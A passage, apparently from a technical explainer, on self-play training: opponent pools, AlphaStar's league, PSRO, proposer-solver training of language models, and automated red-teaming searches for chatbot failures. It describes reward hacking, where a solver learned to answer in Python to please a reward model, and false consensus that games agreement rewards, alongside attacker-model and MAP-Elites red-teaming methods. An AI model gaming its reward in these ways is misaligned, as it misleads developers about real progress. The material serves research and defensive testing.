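The moves still cycle, but the averages approach one third each. In each row, the best reply would win only one game's stake in total over all the rounds, so the exploitability is one divided by the number of rounds.

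Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the method works for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. If each player always chooses an exact best reply to the other's average play so far, giving every past round equal weight, the exploitability of both averages falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. The averages therefore approach the set of Nash equilibria, wherever the players start and however they break ties.

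Fictitious play does not converge in every game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a two-player game, not zero-sum, in which the averages never settle. It does converge in some games outside the theorem, including those in which all players share the same payoff, although training with partners has other difficulties. The theorem also applies only to the players' average strategies, not their latest ones. A developer who deploys only the newest policy from a run of fictitious play gets a single strategy from the cycle, with an exploitability of 1.

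Neural networks don't meet the conditions either. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, and the guarantee for fictitious play allows these only if the errors shrink as training goes on, so it doesn't cover a learner stuck on the same mediocre reply.

### Pools of past opponents

The simplest way to apply this idea to neural networks is to save copies of the learner during training and pick its opponents from among them. AlphaGo Zero uses a weaker version. It trains on recent self-play games from its successive best players, but never plays its current network against an old one to generate data.

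A pool takes up storage and, more importantly, games. If a learner picks uniformly from 100 saved opponents and can already beat 99 of them, it plays only 1% of its games against the one it struggles to beat. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* chooses opponents according to the learner's win rate against them. Suppose the learner beats 99 opponents 95% of the time and the last one 20% of the time, and chooses each opponent in proportion to how often it loses to that opponent. It then plays the last one in 0.80 / (99 × 0.05 + 0.80), or about 14%, of its games.

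Unlike exact fictitious play, this weighting is meant to produce one policy that beats every opponent in the pool. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) argues that training this way exposes the learner to more styles of play. In pure rock-paper-scissors, no policy with a fixed move can beat every opponent, so a learner needs to mix its moves or react to the opponent during the game. A pool also contains only what the learner has already tried, so a learner that has never played scissors can't learn to defend against it from saved copies.

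### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies at the same time and see only part of the map. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), plain self-play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft II players. DeepMind's solution, AlphaStar, trains some agents purely to find weaknesses in others. It regularly adds frozen copies of its agents to a shared pool called the league.

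| Agent | Trains against | Purpose | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | Become the final policy | No |
| Main exploiter | Current and earlier main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents | After each copy it adds |
| League exploiter | All past players | Find weaknesses across the league | Sometimes |

A main exploiter only has to beat the main agent, so it need not be good at StarCraft in general. If it finds a crude early attack that works, a copy of it joins the league, and the main agent has to learn a defence. The exploiter then returns to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human players (KDnuggets, *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players*, 2019). Restarting makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time.

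AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of StarCraft II's races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This result does not show how much the league contributed, because AlphaStar, unlike AlphaGo Zero, also learned from human games.

Training a league takes a lot of computing power. Each of the three main agents, one per race, had one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so DeepMind trained twelve agents to obtain three. If all twelve used equal computing power, three quarters of it was used to train opponents that nobody intended to deploy. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league with one main agent and four exploiters that could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learn from them at 1/30. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method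 for StarCraft II*, gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they become much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to choose opponents. An *oracle*, in this context, is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given opponent. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, starts with one policy per player and repeats three steps:

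1. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture, and add it to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with only rock in its payoff table. The best reply to rock is paper, so it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, and the best reply to that is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No new policy can gain against that mix, so the search stops. This is PSRO's worst case, because it had to add every strategy in the game before it could finish. In many larger games, a small share of the strategies is enough.

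Several older methods differ from PSRO only in step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest saved policy produces the endless chase around the circle. Equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that equilibrium weights can leave a policy unprepared for situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they kept some weight on every opponent.

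The computation PSRO needs grows quickly. Each new policy needs its own reinforcement learning run, and for *n* players with *K* policies each, the payoff table has Kⁿ entries. With 50 policies each, two players need 2,500 entries and three need 125,000. Estimating each entry accurately also takes many games. If each game's payoff is +1 or −1, estimating an evenly matched pair's average payoff with a standard error of 0.02 takes 2,500 games, so filling the two-player table could take 6.25 million games.

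To avoid building the table, Lanctot and colleagues developed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once and estimates the weights as it goes. In laser tag, it cut the loss caused by meeting an unfamiliar player from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, both versions improved faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play later reached a lower exploitability. The PSRO policies won more against weak, fixed opponents. Exploitability matters more to a developer who expects a determined attacker, while one who expects ordinary opponents may prefer the policy that wins more against them.

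Researchers are still trying to make Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) more efficient, as in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026). In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the policies as programs that people can read.

### The spinning top

AlphaZero became superhuman with only its latest copy as an opponent, while StarCraft seemed to need a league. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game's strategies as a shape, with stronger strategies higher up and the width at each height showing how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. For games that people enjoy playing, they expect the shape to be a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

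The top is narrow because the strongest players have few weaknesses that a particular style can exploit. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything, and a player practically has to try to lose to be that weak. Cycles are most common in the middle, because players of middling skill have many styles available, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

In a simplified version of the account, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, and a learner must find a strategy that beats everything in its pool. If the pool holds only rock, the learner can choose paper, replace rock with paper, then choose scissors, and continue in this cycle for ever. If the pool holds all three, nothing in the layer beats every member, so the next strategy has to come from a higher layer.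 Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a pool at least as large as the widest layer guarantees progress to the top. Past the middle, the layers shrink, so a smaller pool is enough.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that real games contain very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each strategy signals an identification number through its opening moves. Once two strategies have identified each other, they play on to a prearranged result. These results can follow any pattern, including one long cycle. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof doesn't show that a learner will meet these cycles, because nobody would seriously play this way.

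For evidence closer to practice, the researchers collected about 1,000 computer players for each of several small board games, from programs that tried to lose up to programs that searched deeply. The groups of players that beat one another in cycles were largest at middling strength. The researchers then simulated training with pools of different sizes. Training with small pools kept cycling, but with pools above a critical size it almost always reached the strongest players. No pool was large enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles, while a pool of one was enough in an artificial game with no cycles.

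On this account, AlphaZero needed to play only against its latest copy because search made even a mediocre network play fairly well, so training began above the widest part of the spinning top. Imitating human players has a similar effect, but in StarCraft the agents still needed a league. This reading assumes that both games have the expected shape and that each project's training setup was about as complex as its game required.

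The evidence for the shape is limited. The experiments used 3×3 and 4×4 Go boards rather than the normal 19×19. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, so results from a sample of 1,000 may reflect how the researchers chose it. Their StarCraft data came from 900 players in AlphaStar's league, where later players had trained to beat earlier ones. That training alone would make the early players look inherently weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured the league more than the game.

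Some games do not fit this shape at all. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so stronger players have to mix more strategies, and the shape keeps widening towards the top. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, shows a similar pattern. The cycles in such games persist as players improve, so a developer cannot count on a strong starting policy to avoid them.

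The theory also gives no practical way to choose the pool size, since measuring the widest layer would require exploring the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve it. A developer can look for cycles among saved policies instead. Playing 20 of them against each other makes 190 pairs, and at 400 games a pair the test takes 76,000 games, or 1.6% of what AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. To count the cycles, the developer makes a matrix *A* with a 1 wherever the row's policy clearly beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal of *A*³, divided by three, is the number of three-policy cycles. If that number grows during training, the learner needs a wider range of opponents. A count of zero is weaker evidence, because all 20 policies may share a weakness that only a newly trained exploiter would find.

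## Letting a language model set and solve its own tasks

The rules of a board game determine the legal moves and the final score. A language model that practises mathematics or programming needs someone to write tasks and check answers, and people do both slowly. In proposer-solver self-play, a *proposer* (called a challenger in some papers) writes the tasks and a *solver* attempts them. Sometimes a model also checks the answers. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model, or are one model with two different prompts.

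One round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. A *data gate*, a filter that decides which proposed tasks training may use, throws out the defective ones.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, and a program, a vote or another model scores the attempts.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the solver to score better and the proposer to write tasks of a useful difficulty.

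As the solver improves, tasks that used to be hard become easy and earn the proposer less reward, so the proposer has to write harder ones. A board-game program gets the same benefit from an opponent that improves with it. But Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, point out that creating a hard position in a game generally takes skill, whereas a proposer needs no skill to write a question that nobody can answer, such as "What number am I thinking of?" Every design therefore needs some way to tell hard questions from bad ones.

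### Why half-solved tasks teach most

Most of these systems train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, and the method works out how far that reward lies from the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing, although the attempts used as much computing power.

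If the solver succeeds on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that all 16 agree is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate | Chance that all 16 attempts get the same reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 1% | 0.188 |
| 90% | 19% | 0.090 |
| 95% | 44% | 0.048 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.010 |

The same figures apply to hard tasks, so a solver that succeeds 5% of the time also wastes 44% of its groups. The solver also learns less from groups in which nearly all attempts have the same result. With 15 right attempts and one wrong, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87. The absolute values of all 16 advantages add up to 7.7, compared with 16 for an even split.

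Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, also give a theoretical reason to prefer tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. They cite a proof that the KL divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the solver's success rate and β is a constant that controls how far training may move the solver. This bound is largest at p = 0.5. Because it is only a lower bound, a solver may still have much to learn from a task it never solves, but a method that compares attempts cannot teach it anything from that task until one attempt succeeds.

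### Tasks that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built their tasks from computer programs. Each task has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Take a program that reverses a list and drops the first item. Given [1, 2, 3], it returns [2, 1]. Hiding one part at a time gives three types of task:

- The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
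- The solver sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. Here [1, 2, 9] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- The solver sees a description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that also works on the hidden half. A program that merely lists the visible answers would fail.

One model both sets and solves the tasks. It started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A filter runs each program the model proposes and rejects it if it crashes, uses software packages that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs in two runs. Two runs catch most unpredictable programs, but one that prints the result of a coin toss passes half the time.

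If the solver succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With eight attempts at a task whose true success rate is *p*, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 26%, compared with 0.50 when *p* is 50%. The proposer therefore gains by writing harder tasks than the half-solved ones that the argument from variance recommends, but more groups of attempts may then contain no success at all.

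Self-play training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its overall average of 50.4 beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although the comparable models had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 tasks that people had collected. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to over 13 with 14 billion. Part of the gain in mathematics may come from better use of what the model already knew. Self-play raised the general Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5 to 38.4 in mathematics, but the version that its makers had trained to follow instructions scored nearly as high, at 37.0.

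Self-play SWE-RL, a 2025 system from Meta, applies the idea to whole software projects. One model plants a bug in working code and then has to repair it. The project's tests act as the verifier. A planted bug has to make previously passing tests fail, and a repair has to make them pass again. These tasks are closer to programmers' daily work than predicting the output of a short function. However, a repair that passes the tests may still break something they do not cover.

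### Tasks without an exact check

R-Zero writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so it has no program to run. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. If a share *a* of the ten answers agree with it, the proposer's reward is:

1 − 2 · |a − ½|

The proposer earns the full reward of 1 when five of the ten answers to its question match, and 0.2 when nine do. It loses some of this reward if the question closely resembles others in the same batch. After each update, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree.

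Answers that agree can still be wrong. If the solver makes the same mistake in five attempts and gives five different answers in the rest, the mistake becomes the reference answer and training reinforces it. The gate removes some badly worded questions, because they tend to produce scattered answers, but it doesn't check whether the most common answer is correct. Removing the gate lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7.

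R-Zero trains two separate models, one to set tasks and one to solve them. When Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles, 63% of the reference answers were right in the first round, compared with 71% for two models, and the single model's mathematics score peaked after that round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. A shared model may work better in Absolute Zero because the computer, not the model, supplies the answers.

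*SPICE* (2025) takes its questions from a large collection of documents. In closed self-play, the proposer knows nothing that the solver doesn't, and it may invent facts. A SPICE proposer that has just read a report on coral reefs can ask about something the solver has not seen and take the answer from the report. The documents also keep supplying new subjects, but they limit self-play to what their writers knew, and if a document is wrong, the answer taken from it will be wrong too.

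*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) moves furthest away from using a verifier. One model acts as both proposer, writing instructions, and solver, following them. A second neural network, a reward model, scores the responses. The game is zero-sum at first, so the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver scores lower. That reward doesn't distinguish difficult tasks from impossible ones. After 1,000 rounds of training, the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank.

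Some runs ended in nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not this helped. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the original model grade each exchange on seven points, such as whether the request was clear and the response useful, and added the grade to both players' rewards. The game was then no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

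One experiment compared trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the original model, using another language model as judge. An identical copy would win a third of the comparisons, lose a third and tie a third. The self-taught model won 40.6%, and one trained on existing instructions won 40.9%. Adding self-play after that conventional training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. The largest gain was on a set of 80 conversational prompts, where wins rose from 23 to 37, but results on another set of typical chatbot questions got worse. A language model's judgments are weaker evidence than results checked by running a program.

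### A test of gates and rewards

When self-play fails, developers usually try to improve the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate, which filters what enters the training pool, matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the output of Python functions it had written. The gate admitted a function only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any readable response could enter the pool.

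They also varied both rewards. The solver earned its reward either by matching the program's real output or by agreeing with its own other attempts. In the second case, an answer that appeared in *k* of 16 attempts earned k/16, whether or not it was right. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The team repeated everything in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, to separate the effects of training from Python's quirks. An expression such as MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) always gives one whole number. The table shows the accuracy of all seven configurations on held-out tests.

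| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
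| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python, all three runs with a gate improved greatly, while all four without one fell below 1%, far below where they started, whichever reward they used. With the gate on, basing the reward on agreement instead of the real output lowered the score by only four points.

The gate runs every program, so the system still relies on the computer to choose tasks, even where it doesn't use the computer to grade answers. The result therefore doesn't show that self-play can do without a verifier. Developers cannot build this kind of gate for tasks that have no such check, like the mathematics questions in R-Zero. The evidence also comes from one small model and two closely related kinds of task.

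### False consensus

Agreement among a solver's attempts can be a useful reward on clean tasks. Suppose 7 of 16 attempts predict that a function returns 12, and the other nine all give different answers. An answer of 12 earns 7/16 and each of the others earns 1/16, so training moves the solver towards 12. If the solver's most common answer is usually right, this improves its accuracy.

If the function prints a random number, no prediction can be reliably right, but the solver can still earn the full reward by always answering 0. All 16 attempts then agree, so each earns a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and training no longer pushes the solver away from answering 0. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones.

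The problem was measured as the solver's agreement reward minus its real accuracy. Without a gate, this gap reached almost 1.0, the largest possible, within about 200 training steps, because the solver agreed with itself nearly all the time and was nearly always wrong. With the gate on and both roles judged without the real output, the gap stayed small.

The solvers judged by real output failed for a different reason. Python can print the members of a set in a different order each time it starts, so a correct prediction on one run may be wrong on the next. Without a gate, the proposer filled the pool with functions whose output varied in this way, and the reward became close to random. In the tiny language, where every expression has one answer, the solvers judged by real output stayed near their starting accuracy, but those judged by agreement still got worse. This shows that false consensus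 does not depend on ambiguous programs.

The tests in the tiny language used 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. The fall from 0.53 to 0.18 is far too large to be due to chance, but the gains of seven to ten points with the gate on are less certain.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python without a gate, a solver judged by agreement among its own attempts collapsed sooner when its proposer had access to the real outputs. This is unexpected, because judging the proposer by real outputs seems safer than judging it by its own claims. Pu and colleagues call it the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They think that such a proposer writes clearer tasks, so the solver's attempts converge faster, though nothing ensures that they converge on the correct answer.

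This explanation is plausible but tentative. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox is only about how quickly they got there. In the tiny language, the solver whose proposer used real outputs finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The practical lesson is only that giving the proposer better information does not protect a solver that is rewarded for agreeing with itself. With the gate on, a solver trained with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

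### How much leakage is too much

In practice, gates let some invalid tasks through. To measure the effect, Pu and colleagues admitted every valid task and a fixed share ε of the invalid ones. They used the configuration in which neither role sees the real output.

At a leakage of ε = 5%, accuracy on held-out Python problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage, but 0.004 at 40%. The team tested no levels in between, so the collapse begins somewhere between 20% and 40%.

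At 40% leakage, the average score over several kinds of test was 0.329, just over half the 0.619 achieved with a strict gate. A developer who checked only whether the model had got worse than before training would have missed this damage, because the average was still slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below that value only at 70% leakage.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leakage rate and how many invalid tasks the proposer writes. If 80 of 100 proposals are invalid and 5% of those leak through, the pool gets 4 bad tasks and 20 good ones, so a sixth of it is bad. Research on fixed sets of tasks has found that training can tolerate up to 15% wrong labels with little loss in performance. In self-play, however, bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next, so errors can compound.

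Even 5% leakage is not a safe limit. A run trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then with 5% leakage had an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run whose gate stayed strict. The run with 5% leakage from the start had done much better than the one that switched, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs and that the thresholds are rough.

A strict gate can also leave the solver short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly while the solver reused old tasks, and hardly at all after step 440. Loosening the gate did not help, because the proposer had run out of new tasks at the right difficulty.

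### R-Zero's plateau

R-Zero stalls even sooner. According to its project page, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training, and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three rounds. After the fourth round, the average fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. *Dr. Zero* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that learn to use a search engine. Their performance peaked within about 50 training steps, a second round added a little, and results after that depended on the size of the model.

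One cause is that the reference answers become less accurate as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each round, and the share with correct reference answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. Another check with Google's Gemini gave 49% for the third round, so these estimates are uncertain.

Wrong labels cannot fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline after a round in which 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models training only on their own output also lose variety and amplify their biases.

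### Diversity collapse

Proposers are as prone to diversity collapse as the 2022 attacker that kept asking about invisibility, but their repetition can be harder to see. Consider two questions:

- A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park has motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels. How many cars are there?

The two questions share few words, but the calculation and the answer, 12, are the same. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it would probably miss this pair. It would also miss a question that the proposer had used in the previous round. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's penalty fell during training, which would suggest more varied questions, even though repetition increased. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose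 from 71% to 84%.

The proposed remedy, R-Diverse, has another model translate each question into a short program that solves it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by symbols. R-Diverse then compares numerical summaries of the programs' content. Using a memory of all earlier rounds, it applies two penalties to new questions, one for resembling any single old question and one for resembling the old questions on average. To keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills, 30% of its training questions come from that memory.

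After five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Diverse scored 52.6 in mathematics and was still improving, while R-Zero had fallen to 42.9, close to its starting score. Removing the memory penalty lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. However, GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's final questions as repeats, and the method only suits questions that a short program can represent.

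Dineen and colleagues use a simpler remedy called *vocabulary dropout*. A language model builds a question from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. For each batch, the method makes a random 15% or 25% of this vocabulary unavailable to the proposer, except for symbols that the question format needs. Because the unavailable set changes with each batch, the proposer cannot rely on one successful template. Making the proposer choose words more randomly did not work because it then produced too few valid questions.

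Researchers found that R-Zero's questions narrowed mostly between the first and second rounds. Two common measures, the overlap in wording and the share of questions unlike any earlier one, barely changed at that point, so they did not reveal the narrowing. A remedy that starts in the third round may therefore be too late.

The results depend on model size. With 8 billion parameters, ordinary R-Zero averaged 39.4 after five rounds, barely above the untrained model's 38.9, while removing 25% of the vocabulary raised the average to 43.8. With 4 billion parameters, removing 15% raised the score from 38.3 to 39.3, but removing 25% lowered it to 36.5. The one-point gain is weak evidence because several of the tests are short competition papers with large margins of error.

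A separate experiment gives better support. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh model on each set. The model trained on questions written with vocabulary dropout scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero questions. Only 20% to 31% of the questions in each set passed the check, so greater variety had not solved the problem of wrong answers. Dropout also lowered scores by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

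Both remedies rely on what the proposer already knows. Outside material, such as the documents in SPICE or the small set of human examples in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives the proposer something new to write about.

### Signs of trouble and what to do

A rising reward is poor evidence of progress, because false consensus also raises it. Developers need to compare the reward with measurements that the training loop cannot influence.

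| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's attempts agree more, but accuracy on checked answers does not rise | False consensus | Stop, tighten the gate and restart from a model saved before the gap opened |
| Most groups of attempts are all right or all wrong | Tasks are too easy or too hard | Change the proposer's reward or the difficulty filter |
| Reference answers are wrong more often each round | The questions have outgrown the solver's vote | Check answers with a program or stronger model, or end training |
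| New questions need the same solutions as old ones | Diversity collapse | Compare solutions across all rounds, and start vocabulary dropout or a memory penalty in round one |
| Almost no proposals pass the gate | The proposer has run out of new tasks | Add documents or outside examples, and keep the gate strict |
| Responses share an odd format whatever the request | Reward hacking | Read a sample, then replace or supplement the reward model |
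| Accuracy falls on the trained task while an overall average holds steady | Other tests are hiding a collapse | Track each kind of test separately |

When no program can check the answers, a developer can make it harder for wrong answers to agree. *Co-rewarding* compares answers to differently worded versions of a question, or takes reference answers from a slowly updated copy of the model. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement among several solvers, since one model may not detect its own confident mistakes. Solvers with the same training can still make the same mistake, so these methods do not replace outside checks.

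Those checks can be small. If 63% of a random sample of 200 reference answers are right, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the fall from 79% to 63% in R-Zero, but not a change of two or three points between rounds. The people or model checking the answers should not know which round each question came from.

A drop in training accuracy can simply mean that the questions got harder. In the human-guided version of R-Zero, the solver's training accuracy fell sharply each time a new batch of harder questions arrived. Accuracy on a fixed set of held-out problems is a better measure of progress. A developer should also save the model after every round, because the best version may not be the last.

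## Setting up an automated search for failures

The target stays fixed in the tests described here, unlike in proposer-solver training, where both models change from round to round. Its developers have finished a version and want to know how it fails before the public uses it. The work has seven steps: define a failure, state what the tester may see and change, choose a search method, reject invalid cases, grade the results, remove duplicates, and have people check a sample. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, has eight phases and also covers reporting and repair.

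### Defining a failure

A crash is easy to detect, even without information about the program's purpose. A logic bug is harder to detect because the software keeps running but breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down, such as a ban on claiming the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Most chatbot and agent failures resemble logic bugs, so the tester has to write down the rule before searching for violations.

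Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. They work for Scale AI, which sells testing services. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, and also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model committed a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and two stayed below 1%. A broader definition of a violation would have raised all these figures.

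### What the tester may see and change

A tester may see only the system's replies, or also the score a safety filter gives each message, or the model's weights. The rules must also specify whether the tester can edit only the user's message or can plant text in documents and web pages too. Anthropic gave government testers early prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, and reports that this access led to more sophisticated findings.

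Access to several versions of a system lets a tester see which layer stopped an attack. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the bare model and 60 succeed once a filter is on. The filter stopped 240 of the 300, or 80%. A tester with only the protected version would see a 6% success rate and could not tell whether the filter or the model blocked the other attacks. Outside attackers rarely have this much access, so a reported success rate means little unless the tester also states the access and the number of attempts.

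### Choosing a search method

| Method | How it picks the next case | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws from ordinary requests | Many trials per failure | Rarely reaches rare failures |
| Prompted model | A language model writes cases from an instruction | Little beyond the trials themselves | Cases resemble one another |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | An attacker learns to cause failures unlike its earlier ones | A training run | The variety may be superficial |
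| Quality-diversity search | Alters the best case from one cell of a grid | Enough trials to fill the grid | People must choose the grid |

If one in 10,000 ordinary requests causes a failure, random sampling needs about 10,000 trials to find each failure. The prompted attacker that Perez and colleagues built in 2022 succeeded in 3.7% of trials, or about one in 27, and their trained attacker needed about 2.5 trials per failure. If training had used 200,000 trials, the trained attacker would have had to find about 8,000 failures before it saved trials overall compared with the prompted one. Most of those failures would also have come from versions of the question about invisibility.

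A *novelty bonus* tries to prevent this by paying the attacker less for repeating itself. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare each new attack with a pool of earlier successes, once for shared wording and once for similar meaning. For a similarity *x* between 0 and 1, the penalty is:

e^(kx) − 1, with k = ln(11/6)

The penalty is 0.83 points for an exact copy and 0.35 for a half-similar attack. If a success earned one point and this were the only penalty, a copied success would still earn 0.17, so the attacker would gain by repeating itself when it found no better attack. A penalty above one point would stop that, but it would also penalise useful refinements of an earlier attack. Tan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter attacker raised its success rate against one fixed model from 21.8% to 67.8%. It had trained alongside a defender that was also learning, so the rise does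 not show how much the penalty contributed.

### Keeping the best case in every cell

*Quality-diversity search* gives variety a fixed structure. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, the tester chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a case from a filled cell and alter it.
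2. Run the altered case and score how badly the system fails.
3. Work out which cell the new case belongs in.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the case already there.

In this example, the search tests a shop's AI assistant and rates severity from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a failure. The grid has four topics and three formats, and the table gives the worst result each combination can produce.

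| Topic | Short message | Long message | Message with a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Delivery | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Account details | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Product advice | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A search that only maximises severity soon reaches the long refund messages. Small changes to a case that scores 9 produce other cases that score close to 9, which is higher than any score in the rest of the table. If the program saves its best 100 cases, all 100 may be long refund messages, and the developer learns about only one problem. A search that uses the grid saves only one of those messages and continues to look elsewhere. It ends with failures in four cells, including one in which the assistant mishandles account details.

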